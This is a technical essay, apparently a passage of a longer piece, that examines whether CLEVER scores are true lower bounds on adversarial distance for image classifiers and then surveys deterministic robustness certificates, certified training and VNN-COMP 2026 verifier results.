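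The two scores also differ widely on single images, which the averages don't show. For runner-up targets, the second-order score was 58% higher on average in the cases where it was the larger, and the first-order score was 77% higher in the cases where it was the larger. If L and a were exact, both bounds would be valid and one could use the larger. Because both constants are estimated, taking the larger score favours whichever estimate is more overoptimistic.

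The same paper adapts CLEVER to networks that process their inputs with a non-differentiable step, in response to a dispute about gradient masking.

### Computing it with ART

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has one function for targeted scores, clever_t, and one for untargeted scores, clever_u. Both take a single input and return a single number, so a user who wants a figure for a test set has to loop over the inputs and decide how to combine the results. (The original script averages them by default and has an option to report the minimum.)

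The user must set four parameters that have no defaults: the number of batches (nb_batches), the number of samples per batch (batch_size), the radius and the norm (l1, l2 or l-infinity). All four affect the score, so any report of the score should list them.

Two more parameters do have defaults. The first, c_init, is the starting value for the Weibull fit and defaults to 1. Because Weng and Zhang ran into bad starting values, it may help to rerun the function with others, such as 10 and 50, to see whether the score changes.

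The second, pool_factor, sets the size of a pool of random points as a multiple of the batch size, and defaults to 10. If every batch comes from this one pool, as the parameter's description suggests, then 500 batches of 1,024 use at most 10,240 distinct points instead of 512,000. The steepest point in the pool would appear in roughly one batch in ten, giving dozens of identical maxima. The batches would lack the independence that the extreme value theorem requires, and adding more of them would not sample any points outside the pool. A larger pool_factor reduces the repetition but uses more memory. Holding 512,000 CIFAR-10 images in 32-bit precision takes about 6 gigabytes, and holding only 10,240 ImageNet images takes about the same.

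## Is a CLEVER score a lower bound?

A CLEVER score is an estimate of a lower bound, and it can be larger than the minimum adversarial distance. The theorem behind it is sound, but the score replaces L, the largest gradient norm in the ball, with the fitted end-point of a distribution. The score is too large if this end-point is less than L.

A score can still be a valid lower bound when the end-point is below L, because the theorem assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. Suppose the margin is 4, L is 20 and the true distance is 0.4. The theorem guarantees a distance of 4/20 = 0.2. But the margin falls at an average rate of only 4/0.4 = 10 along the shortest path to the boundary, so any end-point above 10 gives a score below 0.4. An end-point of 12 would be a poor estimate of L but would still give a valid distance, 0.33. An end-point of 8 would give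 0.5, and adversarial examples would exist within that distance.

For most networks nobody knows the true distance, so the usual check is to compare the score with the distance found by an attack. The attack distance is at least as large as the true one, so a score above it is too large to be a lower bound. A score below the attack distance may still exceed the true distance, so this check can't confirm that a score is valid.

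### Scores against attack distances

Weng and colleagues made this comparison in the paper that introduced CLEVER. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack and I-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. Both attacks succeeded on every image. For three ImageNet networks, they counted the images whose l2 score was larger than the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found:

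| Network | Least likely target | Random target | Runner-up target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

No CLEVER score exceeded the distance found by I-FGSM, but in l2 this is weak evidence that the scores are lower bounds, because I-FGSM's average distances were about 3 to 9 times those of the other attack. In l-infinity, no score exceeded either attack's distance, and the mean scores were at most a third as large.

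Weng and colleagues conclude that the score is accurate for most images. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, they call it a strict lower bound on the distances found by the two attacks for more than 96% of the images. For Inception-v3, they say that when the score was too large, it exceeded the attack distance by only a fairly small amount. They also take the small gaps on most images as evidence that Carlini and Wagner's attack is close to optimal.

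This reading is fair if the score is meant as a rough estimate of distance, but it is weaker as evidence for a lower bound. The percentages in the table count only the errors that one attack exposed, and a stronger attack could only raise them. The argument about optimal attacks is also circular, because it uses the attack to validate the score and then the score to validate the attack. Averages also hide these errors. On Inception-v3 with random targets, the mean score (0.466) was well below the mean attack distance (0.595), although 23% of the individual scores were too large.

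On some smaller networks, even the averages were too large. If every score were a true lower bound, the mean score could not exceed the mean attack distance on the same images. In l-infinity, the mean score exceeded I-FGSM's mean distance once, narrowly (0.014 against 0.013, on the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and runner-up targets). In l2, it exceeded the mean distance from Carlini and Wagner's attack in 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target:

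| Network | Target | Mean CLEVER score | Mean attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

The last two rows may partly reflect a mistake in the experiment. The CIFAR-10 network's mean scores were almost the same for all three kinds of target (0.620, 0.597 and 0.599), while the attack distances fell from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up. The network's untargeted score, which is the minimum over all classes, averaged only 0.219. One would expect this pattern if the calculation used the wrong target class.

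The bounded-ReLU results are harder to dismiss. That network also had the poorest Weibull fits, and it was the one whose score had not settled as Weng and colleagues added batches. Saturation is a plausible cause, because a bounded ReLU is flat above its cap as well as below zero. The gradient can therefore be small at a distant random point where many units have reached the cap, even if it is large near the image.

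### Scores of defended networks

Weng and colleagues also used the score to judge two defences. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and the other defence replaces ReLUs with bounded ones. They report that the scores rose in every case except bounded ReLUs on CIFAR-10, and take this to mean that the defended networks were more resilient.

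For distillation, the attack points the same way. These are the mean untargeted l2 distances:

| Network | CLEVER score | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.721 | 1.500 |
| MNIST, distilled | 0.865 | 1.548 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 0.833 | 1.337 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.130 | 0.285 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.045 | 0.159 |

The gain from distillation is small in absolute terms. An l2 distance of 0.285 on a CIFAR-10 image equals shifting every colour value by about 1.3 steps on the 0–255 scale, and Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded on every image. I-FGSM needed 250 to 500 iterations instead of 50 to do the same. So the low score of 0.130 was a better guide to the distilled network's robustness than a short run of I-FGSM would have been.

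With bounded ReLUs as a defence on MNIST, the CLEVER score rose by 16% while the attack distance fell by 11%. For the least likely target, the score rose from 1.257 to 3.312 while the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. The attack results provide no evidence that the defence helped, and they prove that many of the scores suggesting it did were too large.

### Scores against exact values

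On very small networks, one can check the score without an attack. In *Fast Computation*, Weng and colleagues computed exact l-infinity distances for two small digit classifiers. On the deeper one, the mean score was 0.0385 and the mean exact distance was 0.0682. On average, the scores were well below the exact distances, which is the safe direction, but averages do not rule out scores that are too high on single images. On the shallower network, a slow certification method proved an average l2 distance of 0.918, while CLEVER estimated 0.843. The same paper describes CLEVER as an estimate "without certificates".

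These results don't show that the estimate of L was good. As in the opening example, a score can stay below the true distance despite an error in L because the theorem's bound is loose enough to offset it. Separating the two effects requires the exact L.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) presents LipMIP, a method that computes the local Lipschitz constant L for small networks. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices with a switch for each unit, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. LipMIP writes the forward pass and this gradient as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables (here, the switches) must be whole numbers. A standard solver then finds the input and switches that give the largest gradient norm. If stopped early, the solver still returns an upper bound on L.

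They compared the exact constant with two estimates of L. One was CLEVER's, which used the usual 512,000 gradients, and the other was the largest of only 1,000 sampled gradient norms. The table gives the mean error of each estimate.

| Networks and region | Largest of 1,000 samples | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s, l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 | −42% | −37% |
| MNIST 1s and 7s, l1 ball of radius 0.1 | −44% | −38% |
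| MNIST 1s and 7s, l1 ball of radius 0.2 | −35% | −27% |
| Untrained networks with 16 inputs, l1 changes | −30% | −13% |
| Synthetic data with 10 inputs, l-infinity changes | −33% | +28% |

An estimate of L that is 37% too low makes the score 59% larger than the distance the theorem guarantees, since 1/0.63 is about 1.59. An estimate that is 28% too high makes the score 22% too small. The extrapolation does not reliably correct the sample maximum. On the digit networks, CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients and fitted a distribution to the maxima, but reduced a shortfall of around 40 percentage points by only 5 to 8, and on the synthetic data it overestimated L.

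The speed comparison is also unflattering. In the l-infinity test on digits, CLEVER took about 21 seconds per ball and the exact method 69. In the l1 tests the exact method was faster than the estimate, at 4.6 seconds against 6.9 for the smaller radius. A relaxed version of the same program, which lets the switches take fractional values, gave a guaranteed upper bound on L in 0.2 seconds for the l-infinity test. That bound was 39% too high, which is about as far off as CLEVER but in the safe direction. (On the synthetic data it was 362% too high, so a guarantee can also be very loose.)

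These digit networks had only 60 hidden units, and the balls surrounded random points rather than real digits. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect LipMIP to work on large image classifiers. Their results therefore do not give a correction factor for a ResNet's CLEVER score. The error of the estimates increased as they trained a network on synthetic data, which suggests that the problem grows with training.

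They also prove, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard logic puzzles are to solve, that no efficient deterministic algorithm can approximate L for every ReLU network to within a factor much smaller than the size of the network's description. CLEVER uses random sampling, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but sampling has its own limits.

### What half a million samples can miss

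A certificate requires a number that L cannot exceed. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that samples can't provide one because L is a maximum over the whole region, and the steepest point may not have been sampled. Samples can give a lower confidence bound, which L exceeds with a stated probability, but dividing the margin by that bound gives a distance that is probably too large.

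The chance that CLEVER's sampling misses a steep region depends on the region's volume. If the region fills a ten-millionth (10⁻⁷) of the ball, all 512,000 samples miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁷)^512,000, or about 95%.

In high dimensions, a region with so little volume can still be wide, because almost all of the ball's volume is near its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image with R = 5, a concentric ball of radius 4.974 fills roughly 10⁻⁷ of the full ball's volume. The margin could be steep throughout this smaller ball, where all the adversarial examples of interest are, and CLEVER would probably not sample any steep points.

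If 512,000 independent samples all have gradient norms of 18 or less, then with 95% confidence the points with larger norms fill less than about 6 × 10⁻⁶ of the ball. This statistical guarantee limits the volume of those points, but an attacker looks for a single point. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists Lipschitz estimation by extreme value theory among the approaches with statistical guarantees, which it defines as putting a quantitative error tolerance on a claim. CLEVER puts no such tolerance on its score, so it does not strictly meet that definition.

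A single ReLU can make the score wrong. One example is the steepening margin from the opening section, 5 − 5t − 15·max(0, t − 0.5), where t is now the change in one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image and the other 3,071 coordinates have no effect. The true l2 distance to the decision boundary is still 0.625, and since L is 20, the theorem guarantees a lower bound of 0.25.

With R = 5, a random point in the ball is almost 5 away from the image, but that distance is spread over all the coordinates, so t is typically only about 5/√3072 = 0.09 in either direction. The steep part begins at t = 0.5 and fills about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of the ball, so there is a probability of about 99% that none of the 512,000 samples lands there. In that case, every sampled gradient has norm 5 and the score is 5/5 = 1, which is 60% larger than the true distance.

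If the input had only one coordinate, 45% of the samples would land on the steep part. With 3,072 coordinates, it would take about 50 million samples to have an even chance of hitting it once. Shrinking the ball makes a hit even less likely, because the samples stay closer to t = 0. With R = 1, the steep part fills less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of the ball. Extrapolating from the batch maxima doesn't help, because they are all equal and don't reflect the steeper slope. An attacker can easily find the steep part by following the gradient at the image, which points along the one coordinate that matters.

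Real networks have thousands of units with kinks in many directions, and random points fall on both sides of many of them, so we should not expect this kind of error on every image. But the difficulty is general. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

Two studies describe how estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled function values, rather than gradients, gets harder in higher dimensions. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that this holds for uniform samples, whatever the function. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) uses the volume of narrow cones of sample points to analyse a worst case in which the function reaches its steepest slope at only one point. In d dimensions, halving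 a cone's length without changing its angle divides its volume by 2ᵈ, so a uniform sample's chance of landing in it falls by the same factor.

### Goodfellow's objection

Sampling can miss steep regions by accident, as above, but someone can also hide them on purpose. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a way to do this to any network.

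Suppose an undefended network first passes its input through the staircase function h(x) = ceil(255x)/255, which rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Images stored with 8 bits per colour already have such values, so the network's outputs for them don't change, and any adversarial example stored in that format still works. But the staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point in the ball. The estimate of L is then zero, the margin divided by it is infinite, and the CLEVER score is the cap R.

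CLEVER's theorem does not cover this function, because a jump has no finite slope. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The new function has a very large but finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem applies to it. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that any sample lands on one falls towards zero.

For images, the ramps must be very narrow for sampling to miss them. In Goodfellow's illustration, a ramp takes up a fifth of each step, so about 600 of a random CIFAR-10 point's 3,072 coordinates would fall on ramps, and sampling would hit the steep slopes immediately. For an 85% chance that all 512,000 samples miss the ramps in every coordinate, each ramp could take up only about 10⁻¹⁰ of its step. That is much narrower than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers at typical pixel values, so the construction works mathematically but reduces to the staircase on a real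 computer.

Goodfellow also argued that CLEVER's assumptions can never hold exactly on a digital computer. Rounding makes every function change in small jumps, so any function that isn't constant has no finite Lipschitz constant. Taken literally, this objection would apply to almost any numerical use of slopes, and it matters less when backpropagation computes derivatives from formulas rather than from differences between rounded outputs. His practical example is more worrying. A sigmoid unit, which squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1, can be so flat at some inputs that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The network then behaves like the staircase, even without one being added.

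Goodfellow objects in his abstract that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The most serious problem is that a user can't tell from a high score whether the model is robust or the gradients are missing. A careful user would probably notice the pure staircase, since every score would equal the cap, but not a model whose gradients were ten times too small at the sampled points.

### The reply

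Weng and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that these concerns "can be safely eliminated". They made three main arguments.

One reply to Goodfellow's example is that CLEVER uses logits, so it avoids saturation. It does avoid saturation in the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, and this explains why distillation did not produce a wildly inflated score. But the reply does not answer Goodfellow's example, because sigmoid units inside the network come before the logits and can still saturate.

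They also argue that random samples are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the image. This is true because nearly all the samples are close to the surface of the ball, but that also means they provide almost no information about slopes near the image.

Their main argument is that CLEVER is a white-box tool, meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can leave the staircase out when computing gradients, as an adaptive attacker does with a rounding defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Since h(x) is close to x, the gradient of the network at h(x) is a reasonable substitute for the missing one.

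They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 samples. One transformation cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. These are the mean l2 scores:

| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
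| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

With the stand-in, both transformations lowered the score by about 20% to 30%. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations add nothing to the network's "intrinsic" robustness. Masking gradients therefore no longer raises a defence's CLEVER score, as long as the evaluator knows about the masking and can replace it with a good stand-in.

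Even with the stand-in, the score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound for the network that includes the rounding step. For example, a network might read a single pixel x between 0 and 1 and have the margin 10x − 1. If the pixel is at level 32 of 255, or about 0.125, the margin is 0.255. The slope is 10, so the score is 0.0255, or 6.5 levels. But reducing colour to 3 bits rounds every level down to a multiple of 32. If an attacker lowers the pixel from level 32 to 31, the network receives 0 and its margin drops to −1. The true distance is therefore at most one level, and the score is at least 6.5 times too large, even though the stand-in gave the correct slope for the network behind the rounding. The table can't show whether this happened on DenseNet-121, because it has only one attack distance per target class and no separate figures for the transformed networks.

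The two sides disagree less about known gradient masking than the titles of their papers suggest. Goodfellow had already agreed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew what was destroying the gradients and could remove it, for instance by taking out the staircase. BPDA is a neat way to do that. His complaint about silent failure concerned users who don't know the cause, and the reply addresses their case only with the proviso that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails".

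Goodfellow's concern also applies in a white-box setting, although Weng and colleagues suggest that it applies only in a black-box one, where an evaluator estimates gradients from differences in the output. The staircase has zero slope however one computes it, and a saturated unit gives a rounded-off gradient even in a white-box calculation. The algorithm detects neither case. A designer can inspect the layers for rounding or compression steps, but saturation depends on the weights and the input and is not visible in the architecture. A stand-in also does not help with the single ReLU in the earlier example, where backpropagation returned the correct gradient at every sampled point and the score was still too large.

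## What do deterministic certificates prove?

A deterministic certificate proves with certainty, rather than with a stated probability, that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. It therefore has to account for every point within that distance, including those that CLEVER's samples would miss.

A verifier is a program that produces certificates. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true claim. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is therefore complete but not sound. Certificates from an unsound verifier cannot be relied on, whereas an incomplete verifier only leaves more inputs undecided.

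Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at ε. For the same network, test inputs, norm and radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 images, an attack succeeds on another 20, and a verifier certifies 60. The remaining 10 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. A better verifier or a better attack can narrow that range. If certified accuracy exceeds accuracy under attack, the evaluation has a bug.

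### Three proofs about one small network

As an example, the margin g(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) equals 3 − 1 = 2 at the point (2, 1). Both units are active near this point, so the x₁ terms cancel and g = 2x₂. To reduce the margin to 0, an attacker has to lower x₂ from 1 to 0, so the true l-infinity distance is 1.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. At radius 0.5, x₁ is between 1.5 and 2.5 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the sum x₁ + x₂ is between 2 and 4 and the difference x₁ − x₂ is between 0 and 2. The smallest value of the sum minus the largest value of the difference is 2 − 2 = 0, so the proof fails at 0.5 but works at any smaller radius.

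The bound is too low because the two extremes can't occur together. The first unit equals 2 only if x₁ is 1.5, and the second only if x₁ is 2.5. Interval arithmetic records the range of each unit but not that both depend on the same inputs. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, cites findings that this error grows exponentially with depth.

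Linear bound propagation tracks the shared inputs by bounding each unit with a formula in x instead of a pair of numbers. The best-known version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. At radius 0.5, neither unit's input can be negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The formula for g is then exactly 2x₂, which is at least 1 in this ball. Linear bounds therefore prove a margin of 1 at this radius, while interval bounds prove no margin.

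At larger radii the second unit can switch off, and the formula is no longer exact. At radius 0.9, the calculation goes like this:

1. The input to the second unit, x₁ − x₂, is between −0.8 and 2.8.
2. Replace the ReLU on this range with a straight line that never goes below it. (The unit enters g with a minus sign, so a lower bound on g needs an upper bound on the unit.) The best choice joins the ReLU's values at the two ends and has slope 2.8/3.6, or about 0.78.
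3. Substitute the line into g, which gives g ≥ 0.22x₁ + 1.78x₂ − 0.62.
4. Minimise this over the ball. Its value at (2, 1) is 1.6, and the most it can fall is 0.9 times the l1 norm of its coefficients, which is 2. The bound is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2.

A negative bound proves nothing, so it can't certify this ball, even though the true minimum of g there is 0.2. The linear bound stays positive up to a radius of 5/6, or about 0.83.

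Branch and bound closes the rest of the gap by splitting the second unit into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit is active and g = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2 at radius 0.9. If x₁ < x₂, the unit is off and g = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at 0.9. The same split proves robustness at every radius below 1.

| Method | Lower bound on g at radius ε | Certifies radii below |
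|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 − 4ε | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds | 2 − 2ε up to ε = 0.5, then 2.5 − 3ε | 0.83 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 2 − 2ε | 1 (the true distance) |

With enough splits, this method is complete for any ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic. But the number of cases can double with every unit whose state is uncertain, so twenty such units can give a million cases. A verifier can discard a case as soon as its bound is positive, and can stop altogether if it finds an adversarial example, so how much splitting is necessary depends on the quality of the bounds.

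The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas on a graphics card. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a description by its developers. The α stands for the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU from below. Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and gradient ascent adjusts the slopes to raise the final bound as much as possible. The β part incorporates the conditions from each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, into the linear bounds.

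### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. The certificate is then the margin divided by that constant, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

The simplest constant is the product of the layers' constants, the valid but loose bound from the opening section. In the two-unit network, the first layer can change each unit's input by at most 2 times the l-infinity distance, a ReLU has constant 1, and the final subtraction can add the two units' changes together. The product is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, which gives a certified distance of 2/4 = 0.5. The true constant is 2, which would have given the exact distance of 1. The product is too large for the same reason that the interval bound was too low: both allow for a single input change that lowers the first unit and raises the second, each at its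 maximum rate.

A factor of 2 is harmless on its own, but such factors multiply with depth. Ten blocks that each lose a factor of 2 make the certified distance 1,024 times too small. Loose constants for the activations have the same effect. Luo and colleagues note that earlier papers gave the sigmoid a constant of 1 when the correct value is 1/4. The larger value still gives a valid bound, but for a network with five sigmoid layers that bound is 1,024 times looser.

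In l2, the product for the two-unit network happens to be exact. The first layer stretches every direction by √2, and the subtraction stretches the one direction that affects it by √2, so the product is 2 and the certified distance is 1. The first layer is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, a matrix that preserves the length of every vector. This suggests building networks from orthogonal layers, so that no layer stretches any direction unusually far.

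Training would normally destroy orthogonality with the first update to the weights. One solution is to train a different matrix B and compute the layer's weights from it. If B is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −B, then the Cayley transform, (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, B has one free number, b, and the result is a rotation whose angle depends on b (a quarter turn when b = 2). Training can change b freely while the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at 1. As Luo and colleagues note, the transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix (a half turn in the plane is one exception).

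If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, an input change of l2 size δ moves the vector of logits by at most δ. The margin between two logits then falls by at most √2 · δ, with the largest drop occurring when the higher logit falls as much as the lower one rises. For logits of 7, 4 and 1, the margin between the top two is 3, so the certified radius is 3/√2, or about 2.1. Scaling up the logits doesn't increase this radius, because it scales up the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

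The certificate is still loose if the network's actual slope is well below 1. ReLUs make this likely because they discard every negative value. Many networks of this kind instead use an activation that sorts values in pairs and discards none of them. The constraint also limits which functions the network can learn, and it applies everywhere, including far from any realistic input.

### Training for provability

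A network can be robust without being easy to certify. The function 2·relu(x₂) has the same value as g everywhere within 0.5 of the point (2, 1), and plain intervals certify it up to the true distance of 1. Certified training steers a network towards functions like this one. It computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball and trains the network to reduce that bound, instead of training on adversarial examples.

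Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks, and that intervals, the loosest bounds of all, work best. Other researchers have attributed this to the loss surface, which is less smooth with tighter bounds. But loose bounds also make g look twice as fragile as it is, so the network loses accuracy when training corrects problems that exist only in the bound.

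Most recent methods reduce this price by training on something between an attack and a proof. MTL-IBP, for instance, uses the loss

(1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP,

where L_PGD is the loss on an adversarial example, L_IBP is the interval bound and τ sets the balance. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. That doesn't matter for the certificates, since a verifier produces them after training.

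Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method and certified the trained networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. PGD here means ordinary adversarial training.

| Dataset and l-infinity limit | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
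| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

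(The attack was AutoAttack for the PGD networks, and a combination of PGD and a branch-and-bound search for the others.)

For the IBP networks, the attacked and certified accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points, so the true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. For the PGD networks, it could be almost anything up to the attacked accuracy. The certified accuracies of zero are also rough estimates, because they mean only that the verifier certified none of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. If it could certify a quarter of all images, it would still fail on all of a random 10 about 6% of the time. A certified accuracy near zero means that proofs are hard to find for that network, and isn't evidence that the network is fragile.

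The loss of clean accuracy from certification is easiest to see at 8/255. The MTL-IBP network has a true robust accuracy of at least 35.41%, and the PGD network has at most 35.93%, so the PGD network is at most about half a point more robust. But its clean accuracy is 24 points higher. Someone who uses the MTL-IBP network gives up those 24 points almost entirely for the proof. The practical gap is wider than the one in the table, because larger adversarially trained networks do much better under attack than this PGD network, as the ResNet-18 results earlier showed.

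Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, IBP reached 52.85% in a 2021 paper. Mao and colleagues got 55.99% from the same method with better tuning and corrected code, so part of the apparent advantage of newer methods came from weak baselines. At 8/255, the 2021 figure was 34.97%, and no result in their benchmark exceeds it by half a point.

### What timeouts do to the numbers

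The competition report by Ladner and colleagues includes more recent results. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each network for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Dataset and l-infinity limit | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
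|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

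At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but its true robust accuracy may be higher. The verifier left twice as many of its images undecided, and the ranking depends on how many of the undecided images are actually robust. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network. A paper that reports it should name the verifier and give the time limit and the share of timeouts, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a low score means that the network is fragile or that the verifier ran out of time.

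Resolving the timeouts by allowing more time would take a lot of computing. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks already used about 35 days of computing, at 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen argues that complete verification has become a major bottleneck for certified training, since a better network is of little practical use if proving that it is better takes too much computing.

### How far verifiers reach

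VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 verifiers on 24 main benchmarks, which covered image classifiers and networks for aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and other uses. A verifier solved a problem by proving that the network had a specified property or by finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months, mostly by directing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

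SuperSimple, a very simple entry, shows how much of this success depends on branch and bound. It runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting, and it solved 1,551 problems. On a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, it proved 161 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 418.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The best verifier proved all 18 properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the size of the input changes and on the architecture. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved robustness at 1/255 for 123 of 200 images. On traffic sign classifiers with binary weights, verifiers found counterexamples for up to 36 of the 45 problems but did not prove robustness for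 any.

Benchmark organisers choose hard problems, so these percentages don't estimate how many ordinary images a verifier can handle. For two CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 remaining images within 100 seconds each.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images in the transformer benchmark. It may have a better method, but this result doesn't rule out a bug. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images with known adversarial examples, so the test would rarely expose a verifier that always answered "robust". ACT also gave 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks.

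### Outside the proof

Even a correct certificate covers only the norm and radius in its statement. A proof for l-infinity changes of up to 2/255 does not cover a change of 3/255 or a rotation of the image. A certificate in one norm does imply a weaker one in another, but in high dimensions it can be much weaker. An l-infinity change of size ε to a CIFAR-10 image can have an l2 size of up to √3072 · ε, or about 55ε. An l2 certificate of 0.14 therefore guarantees only about 0.0025 in l-infinity, which is less than one step on the 0–255 colour scale.

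Each proof also covers only one input. For new images, certified accuracy on a test set is only a statistical estimate, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way for 10,000 test images, and it applies only if the new images come from the same source. A user can run the verifier on a new image before relying on its label, but the verifier can only prove that the label is stable, and a stable label may still be wrong.

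Verifiers also have bugs, like other software. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result, and α,β-CROWN gave exactly one. Not all of these were false proofs, since the count includes missing and invalid counterexamples. A bug in how Agate writes out counterexamples partly explains its 955 errors. To catch false proofs, one benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

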